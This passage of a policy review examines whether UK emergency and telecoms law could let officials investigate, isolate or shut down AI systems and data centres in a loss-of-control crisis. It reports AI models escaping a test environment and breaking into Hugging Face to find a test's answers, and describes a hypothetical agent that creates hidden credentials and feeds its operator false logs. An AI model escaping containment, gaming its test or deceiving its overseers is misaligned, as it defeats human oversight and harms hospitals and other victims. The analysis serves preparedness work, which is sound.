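# Do emergency powers cover AI infrastructure? National law and preparedness for AI crises

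## What emergency powers are and how a review tests them against AI

An emergency power is legal authority for a government to act in a crisis in ways that ordinary law does not allow, or does not allow quickly enough. Most countries have laws that grant such powers. Legislatures wrote them for wars, floods, epidemics, blackouts and, more recently, cyber attacks, and officials use them to requisition property, ration fuel or order a company to disconnect its equipment. Few of these laws mention artificial intelligence, but they may still cover it. For example, a power to give orders to "any person" may apply to an AI company. Whether a power over "communications facilities" covers a data centre depends on how a court interprets the phrase.

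AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, cloud services, networks and electricity supply that AI systems depend on. Most of it is privately owned, and all of it is in some government's territory. If an AI system were doing serious harm and the people responsible could not stop it, the government there would want to find out what was running, restrict it, and perhaps switch it off. A review of emergency powers checks whether the law would allow this and what would keep officials from abusing these powers.

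### Three forms of emergency authority

The broadest form is a general emergencies statute, such as the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which applies across industries. In a sufficiently grave emergency, ministers can make temporary rules with the force of law on a very wide range of subjects. Wording that broad could plausibly cover an AI crisis. But these statutes have a high threshold and usually heavy checks, so governments have reason to try narrower powers first.

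A sector statute governs one industry, such as electricity or telecommunications, and includes powers for when things go wrong. Typically a minister or regulator can issue a direction, which is a binding order to a named person or company. *Data centres* (Dalton, Tirmizi and Wah, 2026) describes a draft of Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require data centres to notify the regulator Ofcom of a significant incident within 24 hours, with a full notification at 72 hours. It would also let the Secretary of State direct operators to take specific steps to prevent cyber incidents. Directions can be quick, because the government already knows the companies and the companies already know their duties. But they apply only within the sector, so a statute that binds data centre operators may not cover the firm whose model is running in the data centre.

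Governments can also act quickly under ordinary regulatory powers that were not written for emergencies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order was in effect a global shutdown because Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Governments can use such powers without declaring an emergency, so the powers may lack the time limits and parliamentary votes that lawmakers attach to emergency statutes.

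### Who has asked for a review

The call for governments to check these powers against AI owes much to *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion piece by Jon Truby that TIME published in December 2025. Truby holds a UNESCO post in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore, according to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the Centre for International Law's notice of a later article by him. Naked Capitalism's blog post *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) quoted the TIME piece as new that month. An unsigned rewording, Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, asks governments to make sure their powers cover "AI and digital infrastructure", but Truby's original has only "AI infrastructure". The narrower phrase is better for a review, since "digital infrastructure" takes in most of the internet.

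Truby thinks governments already have the legal tools and need to agree on how and when to use them. Truby's precedents are mostly international: the health regulations under which the World Health Organization declares a global emergency, the treaties that require rapid notice of a nuclear accident, and the 24-hour contact points that police forces keep for cybercrime. Truby lists the domestic review as one of several precautions.

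The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is less optimistic about the tools. According to TIME, it warned in a report that the British government lacks the emergency powers it would need for an AI-enabled disaster, and said the government should be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. The law firm Burges Salmon adds that the think tank wants the government to have the power to direct what AI companies do during a crisis, and wants companies to be required to report serious incidents. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Truby writes mainly about treaties and coordination between states, and a country can have both while its ministers have no statutory power to give companies orders.

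Laws written specifically for AI do not obviously fill the gap. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials to stress-test how existing AI laws would handle a national security crisis, says that "reporting is not response". An April 2026 opinion piece in The Progressive made the same complaint about the California and New York laws, which it described as built for ongoing oversight. It also complained that nobody had proposed legislation for the crisis itself, though bills have since been proposed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap in China, where rules require assessments before release and reports after incidents, but mechanisms for emergency preparedness remain underdeveloped.

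By autumn 2026 the debate had moved on to whether a shutdown power would work if a government had one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers want "kill switches" without having settled who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, argues that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

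### The layers of AI infrastructure

Carrying it out is hard because no single company runs an AI system from top to bottom. Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses, from detection by the developer up to disconnection from the electricity grid, and give a reason why each might fail. Sorted by layer instead of by step, and with a few additions, the picture looks roughly like this:

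| Layer | Who controls it | What an order there could achieve | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Data centre operator | Close the building or cut off one tenant | The operator may be unwilling or unreachable; other tenants may lose service |
| Chips | Whoever owns or leases the servers | Switch off particular machines | The system runs on many machines at once |
| Cloud operator | The company that rents out computing power | Suspend an account, hand over customer records | The agent holds accounts nobody knows about |
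| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Withdraw the model from service | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Deployer | The firm that put the model to work | Revoke the agent's access to the firm's own systems | The underlying model stays available elsewhere |
| Network | Transit providers, internet exchanges | Cut the site off from the internet | One missed connection is enough |
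| Power supply | Utility, grid operator | Cut the electricity | Backup generators and batteries keep the site running |

A direction binds the company it names, and that company can only do what its contracts and equipment allow. In a colocation data centre, for example, the operator rents out space and power, and tenants bring their own servers. The operator can turn off a tenant's electricity, but it usually cannot see what software the tenant is running or stop one program without stopping the others. Deployers face a different limit, according to the commentator Goryachev, who warns that if their agent runs on a model they did not build, their authority to shut it down ends at their own integration.

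Colgan and colleagues give an example in which several layers fail together. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, so no complete list of its access exists, and it feeds the firm false logs. The developer could not comply with an order because its licence gives it no operational control over the adapted agent, and if the firm received an order, its own monitoring would show nothing wrong.

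The obvious alternative is to close the data centre or cut its electricity. That may sometimes be right, but it is also the bluntest option. Many data centres serve large numbers of unrelated customers. Dalton and colleagues note that when Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, the outage disrupted banks, government websites and messaging platforms. Before closing a site to protect hospitals, a government needs to know whether any hospitals depend on it. Closing one site also may not stop an AI system. The strongest systems run across multiple computers and systems, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

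### What happened in July 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human supervision. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that took many thousands of actions over a weekend, gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, and kept moving its control channel between public services. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell them which model was behind it.

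Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. The models escaped the sealed-off test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face in search of the test's solution. The day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. By the end of the month, more victims were known. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the models had also reached customer environments on other AI infrastructure services.

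Hugging Face removed the intruder itself, with no need for emergency powers, and its chief executive afterwards praised OpenAI's cooperation. The episode is therefore weak evidence that governments need to be able to compel companies. It is much better evidence about what officials would know in the first days. Between 16 and 21 July, a minister who wanted to order the responsible company to stop would not have known which company that was. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, but such a suspicion is weak grounds for a binding order. Hugging Face's notice left open whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These situations are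 very different legally, because a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts but not one that strangers have already downloaded.

### The test incident

Using the same scenario throughout lets reviewers compare laws written decades apart for different purposes. Good Ancestors also used this method in a submission to Australia's review of its critical infrastructure law, where it worked through scenarios in which AI data centres are both targets of attack and sources of harm.

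In the invented test incident, AI agents running in a commercial data centre inside the country are disrupting hospitals and payments, and the operator cannot stop them. This is a loss of control, a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer monitor, direct or stop it. The government first wants to know what is running, on whose account, and where else it is running. It then wants that system isolated, with the rest of the site left working. If isolation fails, it wants the site closed.

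Two variants change where the system runs. In variant A, the same system causes harm domestically but runs on machines in another country. In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines, so there is no single site to close and no developer can recall the model.

None of this depends on a superhuman adversary. Colgan and colleagues argue that the case for a power cut-off rests on a middle range of incidents, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that someone can identify. In a civilisational emergency, they argue, governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles anyway. Emergency statutes in general also seem to matter most in crises that are serious enough to require them but not so serious that everyone ignores them.

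### The questions a review asks

A review starts with the trigger, meaning the facts that must exist, or that an official must believe exist, before anyone may use the power. These two tests can give very different results in the first hours of an emergency. Truby expects an AI emergency to look at first like a generic outage or security failure, and would count an event as an AI emergency even where AI involvement is only suspected. That would let governments act sooner, but it would also let them act against an AI company on suspicion alone. A trigger based on effects avoids part of this difficulty, since a minister can establish that hospitals have lost their systems without knowing why. The cause still matters when the government decides whom to order to act.

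The next question is whom the power binds. Some statutes reach any person, others only companies that fit a definition or appear on a list. In the United States, a former official of the federal cybersecurity agency told CyberScoop that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, will eventually be designated as critical infrastructure, but a future designation would be little help in the test incident. Misuse and ordinary breakdowns have owners whom a government can order to act, as Colgan and colleagues observe, but in a loss of control the obvious party to order has already tried and failed. A useful power therefore has to reach several layers at once, or reach parties that had nothing to do with the harm, such as the network provider.

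A review needs to check separately whether the power covers orders for information, isolation and closure, because authority for one does not imply authority for the others. For example, an inspector who can demand documents may have no right to disconnect anything, and a minister who can close premises may be unable to ask whose programs were running there. The review should also consider orders to the victims. Truby's list of containment measures includes switching critical infrastructure to manual control, which would mean an order to the hospital or the payment network. Such an order might still work in variants A and B, where the AI system itself is out of reach.

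A review tests whether the power reaches abroad. A legislature can write a law that applies to foreign companies, but the law is hard to enforce against a company with no staff, property or customers in the country. In variant A, the government may only be able to block traffic at its own networks or ask another government to act.

The speed of a legal power depends on the steps between the first alarm and a binding order, which include consultation, drafting, a declaration and perhaps a court hearing. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports, which suggests that even a company with direct control of its models does not want to wait for a person. No statute will work as fast as software, so the realistic question is whether a power takes hours or weeks to use, and that depends largely on preparation. Chatham House, the London foreign policy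 institute, favours off-the-shelf protocols for AI crises because institutions can activate them without waiting for states to agree.

A review should also check whether anyone could carry out the order, which is the question that reviews of legal texts most easily miss. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. There are practical obstacles too. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The right building would also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. The Future Society says that no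 US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Colgan and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. They think cutting the electricity is unlikely to stop agents that can, which makes variant B very hard to handle with any emergency power aimed at a place.

The review's last question is who checks the people using the power. Truby's standard is that extraordinary powers must be "lawful, proportionate, and reviewable", and most legal systems have some version of the checks that put this into practice. A last-resort condition allows a power only if no other law or measure would suffice. Proportionality requires that a measure serve a legitimate aim and restrict rights no more than that aim needs. In the test incident, isolating one system would be easier to justify on this basis than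 closing a site full of other people's systems. Proportionality should also make officials careful about broad restrictions on AI models, since defenders use them too. Hugging Face analysed its intruder's activity with an open-weight model after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. An expiry rule ends an emergency measure after a fixed time unless someone renews it. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official acted within the law, but often only after the event. By then, a closed data centre may have lost its tenants, and a hospital that depended on it may have spent days without its records.

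## United Kingdom: the Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (UK Parliament, 2004) is the United Kingdom's general emergencies statute and applies to every industry. Part 1 makes public bodies such as councils and the police plan for emergencies, and Part 2 lets ministers make temporary law during one. Neither part mentions AI or data centres, so whether the Act covers AI infrastructure depends on how broadly its general terms can be interpreted.

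### What counts as an emergency

Section 1 defines "emergency" for Part 1, and section 19 defines it for Part 2. Both definitions cover an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. For human welfare, both parts use the same closed list of harms, and an event qualifies only if at least one of them is happening or could result from it.

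| Item on the list | AI incident that would meet it | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life; illness or injury | Failure of hospital equipment; release of a pathogen made with AI help | Few |
| Homelessness | Only indirectly, for example through a fire | Most |
| Damage to property | Agents that wreck industrial machinery | Deleted or copied data, which English law has been slow to treat as property |
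| Disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel | A payments outage; an attack on the grid | Fraud or market losses that leave payments working |
| Disruption of a system of communication | Loss of mobile networks or messaging | Loss of an AI service that people use for other work |
| Disruption of transport facilities | Failure of rail signalling | Failure of a retailer's delivery software |
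| Disruption of health services | Hospitals locked out of patient records | Few |

The Act's trigger depends on an event's effects, so a minister does not have to prove that an AI system is responsible. Ministers can also act early, because the event only has to threaten damage. An AI system's escape from its developer could itself be the emergency, even before the system had hurt anyone, if ministers had good reason to think it would go on to disrupt hospitals or the grid.

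Some serious AI incidents fall outside the list. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed datasets and credentials, but nobody lost medical care, money or communications, so it would be hard to fit under any item. An AI system that steals defence secrets or manipulates an election would also be hard to fit. The security limb adds little, because it requires war, armed conflict or terrorism. Terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and an AI agent that breaks into a company to find the answers to a test has no such cause. The environmental limb covers contamination with biological, chemical or radioactive matter and harm to plants or animals, so it matters mainly if someone uses AI to make a weapon.

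The two definitions differ in geographic scale. Part 1 applies to damage in "a place in the United Kingdom", while Part 2 applies to damage in the country as a whole, one of its four nations or an English region. An attack that disabled one town's hospital would be an emergency under Part 1. Ministers would find it harder to justify using Part 2 powers, although a literal reading might allow it because the hospital is in a region.

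Ministers can lengthen the list without a new Act. Under section 19(4), the Secretary of State may add the disruption of a further "supply, system, facility or service" if both Houses of Parliament approve a draft of the order. Cloud computing would be an obvious candidate. For Part 1, section 1(4) goes further and lets ministers declare that a whole class of event counts as an emergency. They could use it to make councils and hospitals plan for a loss of control over an AI system, but the declaration would not make the powers in Part 2 available.

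### Who can make emergency regulations, and when

Under section 20, the monarch makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations instead. This second route seems more likely in a fast-moving AI incident.

Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations: an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it; and the need is urgent. The test is whether the minister is "satisfied" that these conditions hold, and a court could later review whether that belief was rational. The regulations must open with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the measures are appropriate, proportionate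 and compatible with human rights. The minister therefore has to commit to a legal justification at the start, when the facts are least clear, but the description of the emergency can be as plain as "disruption of hospital and payment systems".

Ministers are also supposed to use other laws before Part 2. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the Act, calls emergency regulations a "last resort option" in its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). The statutory test is looser. Under section 21(6), ministers may use Part 2 even where another law covers the situation, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might be "insufficiently effective". They may also use it if they cannot find out whether the other law applies without risking serious delay. This last ground could matter a great deal for AI, because so many narrower powers are uncertain.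 For example, ministers could use Part 2 if government lawyers could not settle whether telecoms law covers a data centre without risking serious delay.

### What the regulations may and may not do

Section 22 allows regulations to do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do, as long as the minister is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The prerogative is the set of powers that the Crown holds without statute. Among the listed examples, regulations may:

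- requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation
- prohibit movement to or from a place, or any "other specified activities"
- let a named person give directions, in writing or orally
- disapply or modify other legislation
- allow the deployment of the armed forces

This is broad enough to cover every order in the test incident. The list has no express power to demand information, but Acts of Parliament routinely compel companies to hand over records, so regulations could too. The regulations could also bind anyone in the country, including the data centre operator, its tenants, the model's developer, the internet providers and the electricity company. Because directions can be oral, an official could instruct an operator by telephone once the regulations exist.

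Section 23 contains most of the limits on emergency regulations. Each measure must be in due proportion to the aspect or effect of the emergency it addresses. Regulations cannot conscript people, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 of the Act or the Human Rights Act 1998. They can create offences, but the maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine, the top of the standard scale for minor offences. These penalties might do little to deter a large technology company, although most companies would probably obey a lawful order in a crisis anyway.

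Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at the latest (section 26). Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them (section 27). The Houses can also amend them or end them early. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled within five (section 28). Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, but both Houses must approve those too. Ministers must also consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on regulations that affect them, unless the matter is urgent (section 29).

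Section 26(2) preserves anything done under the regulations before they lapse. If the government destroyed servers on the second day, for example, Parliament's rejection of the regulations on the seventh would not affect that action.

The courts have an unusually strong role. They can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but they can quash emergency regulations that breach those rights, even regulations that amend an Act, because section 30(2) treats them as subordinate legislation. Ministers must also have regard to the courts' ability to hear challenges to the regulations (section 22(5)). A data centre company could argue that closing its whole site interfered with its property rights more than the emergency justified. It would have a better case if officials had never tried to isolate the one system causing harm.

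### Why nobody has used Part 2

The Cabinet Office says no government has made regulations under Part 2. It says governments prefer laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already scrutinised those laws and the people subject to them know what they require.

COVID-19 fits that explanation. Ministers made England's lockdown rules under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction. With a public health law available and enough time to pass another, ministers would have found it hard to declare that Part 2 regulations were necessary under section 21. Those regulations also expire after a month, which made them a poor fit for a pandemic that lasted years. Governments that can choose between emergency powers also have some reason to choose the one with fewer checks.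 The 1984 Act let ministers bring urgent rules into force and gave them 28 days to win Parliament's approval, compared with seven under Part 2.

The government might not have the same choice in an AI emergency, because Britain has no AI equivalent of the public health statute and a week may be too long to wait for one. The official inquiry into COVID-19 has recommended that the government consider Part 2 as an interim framework for the first stage of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law with suitable safeguards. That approach would suit an AI crisis fairly well, because thirty days is long enough to write a short Act and Parliament would know much more about the incident by the time it voted.

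### Suspending communications networks

Britain's closest equivalent to a sector power over AI infrastructure is in telecoms law. Section 132 of the UK Parliament's *Communications Act 2003* (2003) lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's entitlement to run a network, offer a service or make "associated facilities" available. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds for believing this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security.

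The section 132 power is much easier to use than Part 2, since it needs neither emergency regulations nor a vote in Parliament. A direction lasts indefinitely unless it provides otherwise, and the provider gets a chance to object only afterwards. Ofcom can make the provider compensate its customers, but section 132 gives the provider no compensation. Section 133 of UK Parliament's *Powers to deal with emergencies* makes it an offence to operate in defiance of a direction, punishable by a fine. Section 132's safeguards are plainly weaker than those in Part 2, although judicial review would still be available. This is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's view that sector laws come with suitable safeguards.

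Whether the power reaches a data centre or an AI service depends on the definitions in section 32, as amended. AI services fit these definitions less easily than data centres do. To count as an electronic communications service, an AI service would have to provide internet access, connect people through phone numbers, or have the conveyance of signals as its principal feature. People use a chatbot or an AI agent for what it produces, and other companies carry its signals. So the ordinary reading is that a model developer does not provide a communications service by offering a model online.

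A data centre has a better chance of qualifying. An electronic communications network is any "transmission system" that conveys signals electrically, magnetically or electromagnetically, together with the equipment used for it. The cables and switches that link servers inside a data centre convey signals in this way, and neither section 32 nor section 132 limits the power to networks that serve the public. Whoever runs those cables and switches is therefore arguably a network provider, and suspending their entitlement to do so would isolate the servers from each other and from the internet.

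The other reason is that the term "associated facility" is broad. It includes any facility or service available for use with a network to enable or support other services that people receive over that network. A data centre that delivers online services seems to qualify. On the same reading, an AI model might also qualify if other firms build their own online services on it.

If every computer that supports an online service is an associated facility, then section 132 lets a minister suspend most of the digital economy indefinitely without a vote, and a court would probably hesitate to conclude that Parliament meant this. The official explanatory notes to the *Communications Act 2003* describe the original section 32 as implementing the EU's Framework Directive, a law about telecoms regulation, which supports a narrower reading limited to facilities closely connected with carrying signals.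 Parliament has also been considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to regulate data centres, which suggests that the government does not regard them as fully covered already. No court appears to have settled the question, so a minister could cite section 132 against a data centre, but the argument would be untested and the owner would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

The power applies much more clearly to internet providers, because they run networks. Section 132 allows restrictions as well as complete suspensions, so Ofcom could forbid providers to carry traffic to or from a particular site without having to decide how the law classifies the site.

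### The test incident under British law

The test incident, in which AI agents in a commercial data centre disrupt hospitals and payments, easily fits the Act's definition of an emergency if the harm is serious on at least a regional scale. The definition lists disruption of health services and disruption of a supply of money.

Section 132 cannot be used to find out what is running, because it only removes an entitlement to operate and includes no power to ask questions. Under Part 2, a Secretary of State could make regulations that require the operator, its tenants and the developer to answer questions about what is running. The duty would have to cover tenants from the start, because they know most about their own systems and the operator of a colocation site may only be able to supply a list of tenants.

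The government could lawfully isolate the system under either law. Regulations could require the tenant to shut down particular machines, the operator to cut their electricity and the internet providers to block their traffic. If the minister wanted to act before the regulations were ready, the quickest lawful option seems to be a direction to the internet providers under section 132. This would probably cut off the whole site, though, because a provider outside the building may not be able to tell one tenant's traffic from another's.

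Ministers could also close the site under Part 2 by prohibiting its operation or requisitioning it. The main obstacle is proportionality, because closure might disconnect other hospitals or a messaging service and so cause more of the disruption that the Act treats as an emergency. Officials would need the list of tenants before they could honestly declare that closure was in due proportion, which is a good reason to make the information duty the first regulation.

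Part 1 offers a quicker way to protect some of the victims. Schedule 1 lists the bodies with emergency duties, and its "Category 1" includes councils, the police and the NHS foundation trusts that provide accident and emergency care. Section 5 lets ministers order these bodies to perform their functions to reduce the effects of an emergency. When there is no time for a formal order, section 7 lets ministers do this by written direction for up to 21 days. They could plausibly use such a direction to make a hospital switch to manual systems. Banks and payment companies are not on the list, so ministers would need emergency regulations to order them to do the same.

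In variant A the system runs abroad. Under section 19(6), the event may occur inside or outside the United Kingdom, so an attack from a foreign data centre can still be an emergency. However, the Act extends only to the United Kingdom, and regulations must specify the parts or regions where they have effect. Ministers could make British internet providers block the traffic and order any British branch of the developer to help, but they could not realistically close the foreign site.

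The Act is least suited to Variant B, in which copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines. Regulations could ban running the model and allow officials to seize computers. But officials would have to find the computers first, and the threat of three months in prison would not deter people who do not know they are running a copy. Protecting the hospitals and payment systems directly would probably do more good.

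On this reading, British ministers already have more legal power than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's warning about missing emergency powers might suggest. Once hospitals are failing, Part 2 would let them compel technology companies to share information and restrict public access to a model, two of the powers the think tank wants. They have much less power before that point, when an escaped system has stolen data but threatens nothing on the list. The response could also be slow, because nobody has used Part 2 and ministers would be trying the procedure for the first time during the crisis. The Act allows regulations within hours, but that is realistic only if officials have a draft ready.

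### The 2026 review of the Act

The government could address some of this in its 2027 review. Every five years it must review the regulations that accompany Part 1, and this time it is considering the whole Act. The Cabinet Office ran a call for views from 14 July to 4 October 2026. The previous review, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022), gave its recommendation as "Amend".

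The call for views asks whether the definition of emergency matches respondents' understanding of the word, and whether any organisations should join the lists of responders. It also asks whether the Act should cover more operators of critical national infrastructure, and whether the "triple lock" in Part 2 is still appropriate. The triple lock is the Cabinet Office's name for three requirements: there must be an emergency, the measures must be necessary and urgent, and they must be appropriate and proportionate. The document never mentions AI or data centres. Respondents could raise them, but the box for other comments on Part 2 is limited to 250 words.

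The question about responders may matter most for AI. "Category 2" responders, which include electricity networks, water companies and telephone networks, must cooperate and share information. No company is in either category simply because it operates data centres, provides cloud services or develops AI. If ministers added these companies, they could require them to disclose information to other listed bodies, through regulations under section 6 or, in urgent cases, a written direction under section 7. Ministers could use these powers before harm reached the scale that Part 2 requires. Neither Ofcom nor the science department, which handles AI policy, is a listed body, so ministers would also have to add whichever of them was to receive the information.

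Ministers could make these changes by order, although the Cabinet Office says that changes to the Act would require a new Act of Parliament. Section 13 lets ministers add responders, and section 19(4) lets them add to the list of disruptions. Both Houses would have to approve either order, but this is a much smaller task than passing a bill.

Ministers have shown some interest in rethinking the Act, though not mainly because of AI. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), taken two days after the call for views opened, the Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, placed the Act among arrangements that "came with the peace dividend" after the Cold War. When a member asked about cyber risks made worse by AI, Eagle talked about basic security in businesses and the work of the government's AI Security Institute. The committee's November report, *Are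 we ready?* (2026), concluded that resilience legislation needs updating and criticised plans that treat each emergency separately. The accompanying summary, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), recommends statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience. Data centres would be natural candidates, since the government already classes digital infrastructure as critical.

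Planning for a loss of control seems to be at an early stage. When asked about loss-of-control scenarios, a Cabinet Office minister said in a written answer that the 2025 National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Chronic risks are long-running pressures, and a hospital or council cannot rehearse for one as it would for a flood. When asked how the government coordinates its preparations, the science department pointed to research at the AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

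The Cabinet Office promised to respond to the call for views within 12 weeks of its closing, so by the end of December 2026. Some members of Parliament have preferred a more direct approach. Alex Sobel's amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would provide an explicit power to shut down data centres and AI systems.

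## United Kingdom: the 2026 dispute over powers to shut down data centres and AI systems

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants ministers to have powers to obtain information, direct AI companies and restrict access to models. Permanent powers of this kind would be faster to use than Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, which requires emergency regulations first, and they could apply before an escaped AI system threatened to cause any of the harms the Act lists.

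In 2026 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already going through Parliament, and it was the obvious place for a power to shut down data centres and AI systems. Backbench MPs, and then members of the House of Lords, tried to add one. The government refused, saying that it cannot simply turn AI off, and in October it proposed its own clause for investigating AI incidents.

### What the Bill already did

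The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, Britain's only cross-sector cyber security law. The regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, such as search engines and cloud computing. They do not cover banking. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 carried the Bill over into a new session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), and it reached its last Commons stages in June.

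The Bill makes data centres a regulated essential service, with Ofcom as their regulator. The duties apply to medium and large centres that serve other companies and to the very largest centres that companies run for themselves, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The thresholds depend on a site's rated IT load, roughly the electrical power it can supply to its computers. Operators must also give the regulator details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). In a crisis, officials would know which large sites exist and how to contact their operators, but not which AI systems were running there. An escaped system could also be running at a site below the threshold.

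The Bill may already require data centre operators to report some near misses. Baroness Neville-Jones wants to remove events that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a "data centre incident", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Under the Bill as it stood, an AI system's escape from its test environment in a large British data centre might therefore count as an incident even if it harmed nobody. But the duty to report would fall on the data centre operator, who may never learn of the escape if the system belongs to a tenant in a colocation site.

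The Bill's emergency power, in Part 4, lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulators and regulated organisations when national security is under threat. When the Lords first debated the Bill that summer, the minister gave two examples of such directions, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. One would tell a whole sector to follow new guidance in a crisis, and the other would require a single organisation to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. The second is close to the power needed in the test incident. If a minister can order a company to remove a human intruder, it is hard to see why the power would not cover an AI agent, provided the threat is serious enough to concern national security.

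Parliament may not see everything ministers order. In committee on 10 February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons, and the minister replied "Yes". Two weeks later, after the committee had received a letter, Spencer raised that answer again on a point of order, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records.

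The larger problem for an AI crisis is that Part 4 directions bind only regulators and organisations regulated under the NIS regime, which may not include AI developers. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the opposition in the Lords, said that AI did not appear to feature in the Bill at all. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tabled an amendment to find out whether the definition of a "relevant digital service" includes large language models and chatbots. If the definition excludes them, a minister could direct data centres, cloud companies and hospitals, but not the companies that train the models.

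Ministers could probably close some of this gap without another Act. The Bill lets them add new sectors by regulations, subject to criteria, and lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if essential services depend on it. An AI company might qualify if hospitals use its model every day. In the test incident, though, the AI system harms hospitals that may never have been its customers.

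### How NC12 would work

The shutdown amendment by Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), is usually known by its number, NC12. Eleven other MPs signed it, from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the proposal, and Computer Weekly described it as a "kill switch".

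NC12 would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", in an AI security or operational emergency. The trigger has three parts. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant network and information systems
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it was acting autonomously
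- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This is a lower bar than the name suggests, because nobody has to die and the harm only has to be reasonably likely. The national security outcome also covers an AI system that steals defence secrets without disrupting any service, a case that Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act handles badly.

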